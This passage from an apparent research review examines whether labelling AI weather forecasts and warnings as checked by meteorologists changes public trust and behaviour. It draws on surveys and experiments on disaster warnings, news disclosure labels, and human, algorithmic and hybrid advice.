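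About two-thirds of the survey's respondents (821 of 1,244) were "not at all" or only "slightly" familiar with the use of AI in weather, and a similar proportion used AI no more than about once a week. These figures suggest that people had little experience with AI, which makes Pope's explanation more plausible. However, they come from a different survey and describe what people said they knew, which may differ from what they had used.

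Bitterman quotes a sample of the respondents' comments. About 50 people with mixed opinions wrote that they didn't know enough about AI, and about 30 opponents wrote that they didn't trust it. One opponent thought AI could make mistakes "where a person would be more cautious". Another wanted trusted experts to be in charge of weather forecasts because people depend on them for safety. Supporters mentioned speed, accuracy and the ability to combine many sources.

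One respondent with mixed opinions thought AI would generally be good for the task, but wanted much more testing before anyone relied on it to issue warnings, and wanted experts to vet the warnings before they were announced. This is very close to asking for a human in the loop, and it fits what most services already do with severe-weather warnings. Because this is one comment from a selection, it shows that the idea occurs to some people unprompted, but not how common it is.

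White goes further in the slides, claiming that emphasising human oversight and control "would be a powerful communication tool". On the same slide, White cites a 2023 global study by the accounting firm KPMG, in which three in four people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurance mechanisms in place. That question was about AI in general, and it was likely to draw agreement because few people would say that checks on a system made them trust it less. The slides contain no test of whether people would notice a line about human review in a weather app, believe it and act differently.

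### What people would do with a forecast

The Met Office asked people to predict their own behaviour, and such predictions can be wrong. Survey respondents have only a description to go on, while someone using a particular forecast has a reason to care about it and usually some other information, such as the sky outside.

After its Red Extreme Heat warning in June 2026, the Met Office surveyed people in the affected area. It found that 96% had been aware of the warning and that 97% of those took action, so about 93% of all respondents knew of the warning and took action. This is higher than the 80% of UK adults who said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts.

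The two percentages come from different groups of people, and the second still depends on what people reported about themselves. Taking action could also mean anything from drinking more water to cancelling a journey, and people could feel the heat for themselves. Still, the comparison shows why stated confidence is a poor measure of how much people rely on forecasts. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI forecast, and a warning that a forecaster issued using AI guidance might get much the same response if the public saw the same red warning.

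Confidence may also depend on who issues the forecast. In an article on disinformation, the Met Office says it has earned the trust of more than 80% of the public. That is close to the share who were confident in physics-based forecasts, which the Met Office says are still the basis of its forecasts and severe-weather warnings. The similarity could be a coincidence, or it could mean that people thought of the Met Office when asked about physics-based forecasts, and of a technology company or nobody in particular when asked about AI forecasts. In that case, some of the gap in confidence would close as soon as the Met Office issued an AI forecast under its own name.

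The survey also compared two extremes, whereas the Met Office expects the next generation of forecasts to combine physics-based and AI models, with meteorologists continuing to refine the details. The published results give no confidence figure for such a combination, so they don't show how the public would react to it.

Most importantly, the survey compared AI forecasts with physics-based ones, and respondents may have made their own assumptions about human involvement. If they assumed that a meteorologist was involved in every physics-based forecast but in no AI forecast, the same results could come from a public that cares about the technology or from one that cares about human involvement.

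In the first hypothetical public, people care only about the model. With or without a forecaster's check, 80% are confident in a physics-based forecast and 40% in an AI one. In the second, people care mostly about whether a forecaster has checked the forecast. Confidence in a physics-based forecast is 80% with a check and 45% without, and confidence in an AI forecast is 75% with a check and 40% without. The Met Office's survey would report 80% and 40% for both publics. Telling people that a meteorologist had checked the AI forecast would not change confidence in the first public, but would raise it by 35 points in the second.

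To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to show the same AI forecast to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them about the forecaster. Experiments on the stated source of a message use a similar design.

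## Experiments on trust in AI weather and disaster messages

No known experiment compares readers who are told that a forecaster checked an AI weather forecast with readers who are not told, though one may exist in a little-read journal or conference programme. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments on disaster warnings and news articles. Most of these compare people with AI but don't test the two working together.

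### A clean test of the forecaster's effect

Suppose the app for the valley town forecasts a low of 1°C. Researchers could show this forecast to everyone in an experiment and vary only the line underneath it. One group would read that a meteorologist made the forecast, another that an AI model made it, and a third that an AI model made it and a meteorologist checked it. A fourth group would see no such line, like most app users today. If the researchers assign people to groups at random, each group should contain about the same share of gardeners and AI sceptics, so any large difference in trust must come from the line.

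The lines describing the forecast should also be true. Researchers could wait for a night when the AI model and a meteorologist working separately both forecast 1°C, then ask a second meteorologist to check the AI forecast. If she leaves it unchanged, all the lines are true.

The effect of human oversight on trust is the difference between ratings of the checked AI forecast and the unchecked one. Suppose people give the meteorologist's forecast an average trust rating of 3.8 and the unchecked AI forecast 3.2. If the checked AI forecast gets 3.5, the check has closed half the gap. If it gets 3.2, people trust meteorologists more than AI, but a meteorologist's check doesn't raise their trust in the AI forecast. An experiment can't distinguish these two results unless one group sees the checked AI forecast.

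People risk nothing by rating their trust, so the experiment should also include a decision with money at stake. Researchers could give each person £10 and some imaginary seedlings. Covering the seedlings costs £2, and losing them to frost costs the whole £10, so covering them makes financial sense only if the chance of frost is above 20%. If frost has followed one in ten of the app's 1°C forecasts, leaving the seedlings uncovered costs £1 on average, less than the £2 for covering them. People who rely on the forecast will leave them uncovered, and the researchers can compare how many do so in each group.

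Relying more on a forecast is an improvement only if the forecast is accurate enough to justify it. The researchers could repeat the game with a worse model, whose 1°C forecasts are followed by frost four times in ten, and show people both models' records. With the worse model, leaving the seedlings uncovered would cost £4 on average, so people should cover them. If adding the line about the meteorologist led just as many extra people to leave them uncovered with the worse model as with the better one, it would have raised trust without making it better calibrated.

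Such a study would need many people. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is that each group needs 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the check raises trust by 0.2 points, each group needs 400 people. A study of decisions would need more, about 1,560 per group to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of people who leave their seedlings uncovered.

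*Label Over Logic?* (2026) used much of this design outside weather, to study how labels affect people's judgement of faulty arguments. Participants rated their trust in a commenter under one of five conditions. Average trust was 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human", 2.93 for "AI" and 2.83 with no source given.

"AI+Human" is the closest label to an AI forecast that a meteorologist has checked, if readers assume that whoever is named first did most of the work. It scored only about a sixth of the way from "AI" to "Human", and the 95% confidence intervals for "AI+Human" (2.88 to 3.23) and "AI" (2.76 to 3.10) overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. "Human+AI" scored about three-fifths of the way from "AI" to "Human".

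A weather service could see the same effect. "An AI forecast checked by a meteorologist" and "a meteorologist's forecast made with AI" might both describe a forecast that a meteorologist looked at for ten seconds. If people reading forecasts react like the people in this study, the second description would raise trust far more than the first, and a service would have an incentive to use it even when the AI had done nearly everything.

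The study's results also suggest caution about measuring trust only with ratings. Participants' trust in the commenter correlated at 0.89 with their overall evaluation of the commenter, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two scales may mostly have measured a single general impression, which is very different from a decision about seedlings.

### Government and AI warnings in China

Two online experiments with a total of 599 residents of China compared disaster warnings from the government with warnings from AI. According to a summary of *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, people trusted the government warnings more. When both sources gave the same message, trust rose further, and so did people's intention to protect themselves. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

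A government differs from an AI system in more than being human, since it also has legal authority, a reputation, and rescue services it can send. The summary attributes part of people's trust to institutional authority. A government could also use an AI model to produce its warnings, and then the contrast between "government" and "AI" would be about who issued the warning, not how it was produced. Researchers would have to vary the issuer and the method independently, for example by comparing a government warning produced by an AI model with one produced by a forecaster.

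*Humanizing the Forecast* (Olaiya, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment in which American and Chinese readers saw news reports attributed to either a person or an algorithm. The Americans generally rated the reports attributed to a person higher for quality, while the Chinese readers preferred those attributed to an algorithm online, but neither group trusted one kind significantly more than the other. If the same is true of disaster warnings, the Chinese government's advantage may come more from its authority than from the people who work for it. This is a guess, because reading a news report is very different from responding to a disaster warning.

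Two agreeing warnings, one from a person and one from a machine, give a reader more information than one reviewed warning. The finding about agreement is therefore not direct evidence for human oversight, even though a person and a machine support the same message in both cases.

It is reasonable for a reader to trust two agreeing warnings more than one. Suppose frost occurs on 10% of nights, and the AI system and the government each warn on 80% of frosty nights and 10% of other nights. After a single warning, the chance of frost is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If both warn and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 0.064 ÷ (0.064 + 0.009), or about 88%.

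If the AI system drafts the warnings and a forecaster approves them all unread, the chance of frost after a warning is still 47%. If she stops half the false alarms and none of the correct warnings, the chance rises to 64%. Readers see the same message in both cases, so they can't tell from it how good the review was.

Human review is most valuable when the person and the machine disagree, and the Chinese experiments also included conflicting warnings. When warnings conflicted, anticipated regret mattered more. People imagined how they would feel if they ignored a warning and disaster struck, which contributed to a tendency to follow the more severe warning.

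People's tendency to follow the higher of two warnings could weaken a forecaster's correction. If an AI app warns of a severe flood and the weather service, after checking, issues only a moderate warning, people who see both may act on the app's. The correction would work better if it replaced the AI's warning before anyone saw the original. A forecaster who raises a warning's level has an easier job because people already lean that way. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do, and people may act differently when evacuating means spending money and losing a night's sleep.

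### A hurricane alert from a person or an AI system

*To run or not to run*, an abstract for a communication conference in July 2025, describes a planned experiment with 420 people from a densely populated, disaster-prone community. Participants scroll through a simulated social media feed containing an alert about an approaching hurricane, with an evacuation order and the location of a shelter. The alert names either an AI system or a person as its source, while the wording and pictures stay the same. Half of each group gets a wrong shelter address, so that the researchers can compare reactions to human and AI mistakes.

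Because only the source changes, a difference in trust would be much easier to interpret than the Chinese result. The researchers also planned to ask whether people would follow the alert, share it and help others. They expected people to find the AI alert less credible, but the abstract reports no results.

The design has no alert that an AI system wrote and a person checked. Adding one would take only another line of text, but fewer participants would see each source. With two sources, 210 people see each, and by the rule of thumb the study can usually detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. With three, 140 people would see each, and the smallest difference the study could usually detect would rise to about 0.34. The gap between "AI+Human" and "AI" in *Label Over Logic?* was probably smaller than 0.28.

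### Messages that mention human oversight

Cheng makes the most direct claim that human oversight raises trust in emergency messages. The claim appears in *Building trust in AI during crises*, a summary published by the Arthur W. Page Center, a Penn State research centre that funded the work. Cheng's team surveyed crisis communication professionals and members of the public in the United States and the United Kingdom. The public wanted to know when AI had helped to create a message. Cheng writes that trust increased when messages made this clear, "especially when messages highlighted human oversight".

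Weather services would hope for this result, but the summary gives too little detail to judge it. It omits the sample size, the size of the increase in trust, and whether the team randomly assigned people to messages with and without a mention of oversight. No full paper with these details has been found.

The missing details matter because different kinds of study could be summarised in the same sentence. In an experiment, the team would show different messages to different groups and compare their ratings. In an opinion survey, like KPMG's on assurance mechanisms, the team would only ask people whether oversight would make them trust a message more. Elsewhere Cheng writes that higher trust in AI "led to" stronger trust in organisations in the UK. A survey could show that the two are correlated, but not that one caused the other, because people who trust AI may be more trusting in general.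 The team later developed a protocol under which a human expert reviews every AI-generated message, so the finding supports a practice the team recommends.

Other experiments have found that disclosing AI use lowers at least some kinds of trust. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Readers who were told at the start that AI had generated the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but their view of the institution's credibility did not fall. Those who learned about the AI only afterwards came to see the source as much less trustworthy and less transparent.

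Cheng's result and the health experiment's could both be right. The health messages disclosed AI use, while Cheng's strongest effect came from messages that also highlighted human oversight, which might offset the effect of mentioning AI. Cheng may also have measured trust in the organisation rather than belief in the message, and up-front disclosure did not reduce trust in the organisation in the health experiment. The difference matters for a weather service because a reader who respects the service for its honesty but doubts its flood warning may still stay at home.

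*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles, suggests that mentioning human oversight may not restore lost trust. It compared articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. The detailed disclosure confirmed that human editors had overseen the work, described the steps that used AI and told readers how to report errors. Readers gave articles with the detailed disclosure lower trust scores and were less likely to subscribe, while the one-line disclosure did about as well as none.

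The detailed disclosure changed several things at once, so its results don't show that the sentence about editors lowered trust. That sentence may have raised trust a little while the list of AI steps lowered it by more. But services that describe their oversight usually have to describe the AI as well, so the combined effect is relevant to real labels. The experiment also recorded whether readers checked sources. They did so least often when the article disclosed nothing, so a label may encourage some healthy checking even if it lowers trust.

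Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports mixed results from a trial in ten newsrooms. Trusting News, which advises journalists on trust, suggested that each disclosure explain how the newsroom had used AI, why, and what human oversight it had kept. Each newsroom wrote its own disclosures, which varied in length, style and position. This made the trial realistic, but like the detailed news label, it can't isolate the effect of mentioning oversight.

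None of these studies establishes how much a label changes behaviour. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) varied whether an article about a public policy proposal carried an AI label. The label made people think the article was less accurate but had limited other effects. Similarly, gardeners might think a frost forecast with an AI label is less accurate but still cover their plants as they would have without the label.

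Trust may also depend on whether a message names the human involved. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment with press releases from an imaginary chocolate company whose bars had made people ill. Some releases named a spokesperson, Chris Smith, as the source, and others named an AI system. People found the human more credible. Forecast labels, however, usually mention a "meteorologist" without giving a name. Weather services with familiar television presenters could test whether readers respond more to a "checked by" label that includes one.

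### Weather articles written by AI

The only study in this group that used ordinary weather forecasts came from the University of Bologna. Olaiya and colleagues built a system that took temperature, wind and sky conditions from a free weather data service and passed them to an OpenAI language model, which wrote an article of up to 300 words. Although AI wrote the article, the study didn't set out to test an AI forecast, and the same article could have described the output of a physics-based model.

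Sixteen people aged 22 to 34 read an article and rated it on a five-point scale. The researchers then told them that AI had written it and gave them a second article to rate. Average trust was 3.38 for the first article and 3.69 for the second.

The results don't show that honesty about AI raised trust. The averages correspond to totals of 54 and 59 points across 16 people, so the increase would disappear if five people had each given the second article one point less. The two articles also had different texts. The second scored 0.44 points higher for readability, which is more than the rise in average trust, so people may have just liked it better.

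The researchers revealed who had written the first article but not the second, then asked people to guess who wrote the second. Eight guessed AI, four guessed a person, and four weren't sure. AI had written both. The study included no human-written article and no article that a forecaster or editor had checked, so it lacks the comparison needed to show the effect of oversight.

The study's support for oversight comes from participants' comments. One welcomed AI for rewriting text but objected to "generating content without supervision", and another thought a person should always do the final review. In the survey questions, participants agreed strongly that newspapers should disclose their use of AI (4.13 out of 5). They agreed less that they would trust an AI article more than one from a reputable newspaper (2.63).

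Half the participants said their opinion of AI-written news would depend on the subject. For medicine or current affairs, they tended to want a human author or at least an expert reviewer, while some thought AI could handle data-driven subjects like the weather more reliably. If this view is common, a note that a forecaster checked the message might add little to trust in a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, because readers see little need for a check. The note could matter more for a flood warning, where a mistake is as serious as it would be in medicine. An experiment would need to include both kinds of message to test this.

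### Trust in translated warnings

The National Weather Service's AI translations would be a good subject for such a test, since forecasters review some of them but urgent ones can go out unreviewed. Research on public reactions to them has only just begun. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues cite a 2026 conference talk by Gaviria Pabón and colleagues on how Spanish speakers respond to AI and human versions of the agency's products, and are waiting to collect more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the translation website before analysing them.

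Those ratings can't show whether review raises trust. People choose whether to vote, and a thumbs-down could mean that the Spanish was clumsy, that the reader distrusts AI or that the forecast was wrong.

*Mas Allá de las Palabras*, Gaviria Pabón's dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, uses a survey experiment to study how Spanish speakers judge the quality of AI-translated tropical alerts. It also examines how those judgements affect whether people understand the alert, believe it, think it applies to them and feel able to act. The abstract does not report results. A link between judgements and responses would not by itself show that one causes the other, because people who already trust the agency may both rate its translations higher and follow its advice more readily. Only comparisons between randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem.

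Gaviria Pabón also interviewed 25 Spanish speakers in the Tampa Bay area a year after Hurricane Milton struck Florida in October 2024. She reports in the Natural Hazards Center's *La voz de la experiencia* that they said alerts in Spanish helped them understand what was happening, trust the information more and feel more confident about how to prepare. The interviews didn't compare AI translations with human ones, but they suggest that, for many readers, having any clear Spanish version could matter more than whether it was reviewed.

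People in those households often got human help from outside any weather service. Some relied on friends, neighbours or colleagues with more experience of hurricanes, particularly from Puerto Rico or Cuba, who turned the alerts into practical advice. Others understood the warnings but stayed at home because they were unsure about shelters or worried about transport and cost. An experiment that measured trust only by evacuation would count these people as distrustful, even though they believed the forecast.

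Human translations of warnings can also be unclear. In 1987, a tornado killed or injured 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, many of whom spoke only Spanish. Yoksoulian (2026) writes that the town's only Spanish-language radio station passed on the official warning, but the literal translation failed because "warning" had no Spanish equivalent. Researchers testing translations should therefore check that people understood the message before asking how much they trusted it.

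An experiment could also test how readers interpret the National Weather Service's description of the human role in its translations. The agency says on its translation website that AI models generate the translations automatically and that professional translators and bilingual forecasters trained those models. Readers might take this to mean that a forecaster has checked the warning they are reading, although the description mentions people only in training the models.

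The agency could test this with translations that a bilingual forecaster had reviewed and left unchanged. Volunteers would all read the same Spanish text. One group would be told only that AI had translated it, a second that forecasters had trained the AI, and a third that a forecaster had checked this translation. Researchers could then ask volunteers what the warning meant, how much they trusted it and whether they thought anyone had reviewed it, and record whether they opened the link to the evacuation map. If the second group believed in a review as often as the third, the statement about training would be increasing trust by leading readers to assume a review that it doesn't mention.

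## Experiments on mixed human and AI advice in other fields

Several experiments on financial and political forecasts have compared advice that a person and a machine produced together with advice from each alone, a comparison that is missing for weather. Many also measure reliance by recording how far people change their own estimates after seeing the advice. People often say they prefer the combined advice, but these experiments give little sign that they rely on it more.

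### Stock-market forecasts from analysts and AI

The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* describes experiments by Francesco Stradi and Gertjan Verdickt with 3,600 people in the United States. The main experiment, in August 2024, had 1,800 participants, all with some investing experience. They first predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next 12 months. They then read a forecast of 5% and could revise their prediction.

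Only the stated source of the forecast varied. One group read that it came from analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, another that it came from Goldman Sachs analysts who used advanced AI tools, and a third that it came from an advanced AI model. Stradi and Verdickt paid participants £9 an hour and promised €50 to each of the five whose predictions turned out closest. With 1,800 people competing, the bonus was worth an average of about 14 cents per person, so it gave them only a weak reason to be careful.

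The main measure was how far people moved toward the forecast, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the forecast. This share was 0.524 for the analysts' forecast, 0.056 lower when the analysts used AI, and 0.027 lower for the AI model alone. At these rates, an investor who first expected a return of 15%, about 10 points above the forecast, would lower that estimate by 5.2 points after reading the analysts' forecast, 4.7 points if the analysts had used AI, and 5.0 points if the forecast came from the AI model alone.

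These differences are small. Chance could easily explain the one between the analysts and the AI model. The one between the analysts with and without AI has a p-value of 0.037, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but this rises to 0.064 when the analysis controls for age, income, attitudes to AI and other factors.

Participants also rated the forecast's credibility on a seven-point scale. The averages were about 4.39 for the analysts, 4.26 for the analysts with AI and 4.14 for the AI model. The university's summary gives the same order. However, participants relied least on the forecast from the analysts with AI. On both measures, the gap between the analysts with AI and the AI model is too small to support a firm conclusion about which ranks higher.

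Even so, the results suggest that adding a person to an AI forecast is not enough to make people rely on it more. People moved no further towards the combined forecast than towards the AI model's, even though the combination had the apparent advantages of expert analysts and a famous bank's name. A weather service that announced "our meteorologists now use AI" might get a similar response.

Stradi and Verdickt's result might not apply to a service that announced "a meteorologist checks every AI warning." Their participants read that analysts had used AI tools, but nothing about anyone checking the output, so some may have imagined analysts handing their work over to a computer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about vague claims of human involvement than about a specific promise of review.

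The penalty for using AI also varied with participants' knowledge of AI, which was measured by a five-question quiz on its everyday uses. According to the fitted results, people who got three answers right moved 0.62 of the way towards the analysts' forecast when the analysts worked without AI, but only 0.49 of the way when they used it. Among people who got all five right, the figures were 0.44 and 0.45, so there was no penalty. This is one of several comparisons between groups, which makes it less certain than the main result. If it holds for weather, the penalty could be larger among app users, since most respondents in Bitterman's survey knew little about AI in forecasting.

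Three smaller experiments, with 600 people each, tested variations. Replacing "an advanced AI model" with ChatGPT did not make people more receptive, although they were presumably more familiar with ChatGPT. In another experiment, people learned the source of the forecast only after revising their own prediction. Those who learned that AI was involved then found the forecast less credible.

In the last experiment, some participants read which method the AI model used. They moved further towards the forecast if the method was ordinary least squares, a simple way of fitting a line to data, than if they read nothing about it. Mentioning a deep neural network had no clear effect. Yet Stradi and Verdickt point out that such simple methods have done worst at predicting returns in other research. Technical details can evidently raise reliance for reasons unrelated to accuracy, perhaps because the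 simpler name sounds familiar. A weather service could have the same effect if it chose which facts about its model to publish according to how much users liked them.

### Preferring a combination without relying on it more

Investors gave combined human and AI advice a middling rating, but people in other experiments said they liked it best. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) ran two studies in which people forecast world events. Participants preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. The second study also offered hybrid advice, which combined human and algorithmic sources, and participants preferred it for both subjects.

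These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People decided whether to revise their forecasts based mainly on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them. Whether the adviser was a person, an algorithm or both made no difference.

Participants in these studies didn't choose their adviser, and the effect might be stronger among people who choose to combine human and AI advice. Himmelstein (2022) registered a plan to test a similar idea in *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*. In earlier studies, people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have made them more accurate on average. When given a choice, they picked hybrid advice most often, even when looking at it reduced the bonus they could earn. Himmelstein expected people to revise more often and become more accurate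 when hybrid advice was available.

*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), published in the journal *Decision*, reports two experiments in which people tended to choose a hybrid human–algorithm adviser. Contrary to expectations, they revised their forecasts no differently after consulting it, and their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't choose it. When people were charged for advice, they asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy from it.

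The preference may affect which adviser people choose but not whether they act on the advice, because these are different decisions. A gardener comparing two apps may have only their descriptions to compare, and "AI checked by meteorologists" sounds better than "AI". Once she has installed one and it forecasts 1°C, she thinks about her seedlings, the clear sky and the trouble of going outside. Human oversight could therefore help a company win customers without changing what they do on a cold night. The company might reasonably call that a success, but it would not show that users relied more on the forecasts.

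Of these experiments, the one in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice most like an AI forecast with human oversight. It compared advice from human experts, algorithms and human-in-the-loop systems, which the paper describes as combining an algorithm's output with human oversight and expertise. Participants expected the human-in-the-loop systems to be the most accurate, but used their advice no more than advice from the other two sources.

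Cillo and colleagues also told some participants how accurate each source was. This increased the use of advice from all three kinds of source, and participants used the more accurate sources more, regardless of kind. For a weather service, this supports publishing the app's record, such as how often its overnight lows were within two degrees, rather than stating that a meteorologist was involved. The record would include any improvement the meteorologists made, and it could also lead to better calibrated trust, because a service whose reviewers added nothing would have no improvement to show.

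Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people who checked facts with help from AI predictions. Participants used the predictions too little, more because they were overconfident in their own knowledge than because they had too little confidence in the AI. A label that makes the adviser look better would not correct that overconfidence. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which is a concern for weather services that want forecasters to review confident AI guidance closely.

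### An older disagreement about people and algorithms

Experiments that compare only human and algorithmic advice have reached opposite conclusions. *The Relative Influence of Advice From Human Experts and Statistical Methods on Forecast Adjustments* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that people gave more weight to stock price advice when they thought it came from a human expert. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

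Logg and colleagues measured this with a formula that researchers in the field commonly use:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a gardener expects a low of 3°C, sees a forecast of 1°C and settles on 2°C, the weight she gave the forecast is (2 − 3) ÷ (1 − 3), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and 1 means she adopted it completely. According to Logg and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, though they would usually be more accurate if they gave a randomly chosen adviser's estimate the same weight as their own.

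In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the correct answer. Those who read that an algorithm had calculated it gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. People also favoured the algorithm when predicting how songs would do in the charts and how attractive one person would find another. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attractiveness experiment, and those researchers expected the opposite.

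The two findings may differ because the human advisers did. Önkal and colleagues used a human expert, whereas the people in the photograph experiment were strangers with no special knowledge. Both results would follow if people trust experts most, algorithms next and strangers least. The tasks also differed, and people may well believe that judging the stock market takes experience while guessing a weight from a photograph is a matter of measurement.

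Logg and colleagues suggest that most people are comfortable with weather forecasts from meteorological models "rather than one's neighbors" because services have used such models for decades. But a weather service offers its users a meteorologist, so in this respect its position is closer to the experiment with the human expert.

Studies also disagree because some compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another participant's. Such experiments can make people look hostile to algorithms when they are only overconfident, as Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checkers were.

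Expertise also affects how much people rely on algorithmic advice. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Weather forecasters may differ because they work with models every day, but they may still respond to AI differently from app users.

More recent work suggests that differences in method may explain some of the conflicting findings on whether people prefer human or algorithmic advice. In a preprint, Logg and Schlund (2024) argue that much of the disagreement comes from comparing hypothetical judgements with real ones. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) examines conflicting findings about feedback. In earlier studies where people made predictions from a set of clues, they preferred algorithms if they didn't see the outcomes and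 human judgement if they did. Studies where people extended a series of past values found the reverse. However, the first group of studies asked people which forecast they preferred, while the second measured how they used advice, so the method could have produced the contradiction.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies of advice. It shows a problem with the usual measure of advice-taking, because people often either keep their own estimate or adopt the advice entirely. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised, and complete adoption was fairly rare. The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether people prefer advice from humans or algorithms. The programme for the same conference session describes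 another study, of algorithmic and hybrid advice, that found appreciation of algorithms and no aversion to them.

An average weight can hide these differences, which matter when people have to act. For example, 100 gardeners might all expect a low of 5°C and cover their plants only if they expect less than 2°C. Their app then forecasts 1°C. The average weight is 0.5 if every gardener settles on 3°C, and also if half adopt the forecast and half ignore it. Nobody covers their plants in the first case, but 50 gardeners do in the second. A study of forecast labels should therefore report how many people ignored the forecast, as well as the average change.

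### Control by the user and control by an expert

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an algorithm they know is imperfect if they can change its forecasts, even slightly.

This may not be evidence for human oversight, because the person who can correct the machine in Dietvorst and colleagues' research is the user. People can value their own control without caring whether a stranger has any. The user knows what she changed and why, and if she is overconfident in her own judgement, she will probably like the changed forecast better. When a forecaster she has never met changes the number, she sees only the result, and she may not agree with the change or even know about it.

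A weather app could use the finding more directly by letting users adjust its forecasts. A gardener who knows that her garden is usually two degrees colder than the town could tell the app to subtract two degrees from its overnight lows. She might then rely on the forecast more, but whether she should depends on how good her correction is. If the service has already allowed for cold air collecting in the valley, her correction will make the forecast worse. The app could check her correction if she entered readings from a thermometer in her garden.

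Dietvorst and colleagues' finding may apply more closely to forecasters, who themselves use AI guidance. A forecaster who can edit an AI forecast may be more willing to start from it than one who has to accept or reject it whole. This would help when the AI guidance is better than what she would otherwise use, even if she makes few changes.

Some weather customers have control that falls between these two. An airport manager who can phone a meteorologist, describe the runway and ask why the fog forecast has changed can influence the advice without editing it. Results from studies of an unseen reviewer may understate how much a person adds when the customer can talk to them.

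### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

The wording of a label can also lead readers to assume there was less human control than there was. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found that readers doubted headlines with this label even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers taking "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything.

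Other experiments may have the same problem. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* tested a label stating that ChatGPT had generated a news report, which hardly suggests that a journalist was involved. In a representative sample of 3,861 British adults, the label lowered the report's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also made readers less interested in the policy the report described, but no less supportive of it.

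Some participants had first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. The researchers expected this to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Perhaps readers who had learned that AI-written news was common found the label less alarming. An explanation of AI forecasting might do the same for weather, although the technology is different.

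If app users make the assumption that Altay and Gilardi describe, "AI-generated forecast" is a poor label for a mixed forecast. Users would think a computer had worked alone, when a forecaster may have chosen the model, lowered the predicted temperature and written the warning. A more precise label would describe what each did: "An AI model calculated tonight's low. A meteorologist compared it with local readings at 6 pm and lowered it by two degrees." This wording would correct the false assumption and give users a better reason to trust the number than "human oversight" does.

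For most temperatures in an app, however, the assumption would be close to the truth. If a service's models produced the number and no forecaster looked at it, the service shouldn't soften "AI-generated" by mentioning its meteorologists. Readers may doubt the forecast more than it deserves, but the service should respond with evidence of its accuracy. Precise wording may not restore trust, since the detailed disclosure in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* lowered it despite mentioning human editors.

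### Which results should carry over to weather

People can check a weather forecast sooner than the forecasts in these experiments. Stradi and Verdickt's investors would have to wait a year to check one forecast, while a gardener can check the predicted overnight low every morning. The influence of accuracy should therefore carry over well, at least for everyday forecasts, because users can judge the app partly from experience and can tell whether a service's published record is true.

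People may still care about the source of a forecast after they see how accurate it has been. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to the human forecaster. If weather users react the same way, a winter of good frost forecasts could earn an app more trust when its users credit a meteorologist than when they credit an AI model. An experiment that shows each person a single forecast would miss this effect.

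The gap between the advice people say they prefer and the advice they use should also carry over. It has appeared in experiments on world events and in Cillo and colleagues' comparison, both when people received advice automatically and when they chose their adviser. It also fits the heatwave of June 2026, when more Britons acted on the red warning than surveys of confidence might have suggested. A poll showing that most people want meteorologists to check AI forecasts would be believable, but it would be weak evidence that labelling forecasts as checked would change people's behaviour.

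These experiments may be a better guide to how people treat forecasts for the same day than forecasts for several days ahead. In nearly all of them, people began with their own estimate, and in Himmelstein and Budescu's studies the distance between that estimate and the advice was one of the main influences on whether they revised it. People can estimate tonight's weather by looking at the sky, but few have their own estimate of next Thursday's temperature. Without one, they might pay more attention to who made the forecast.

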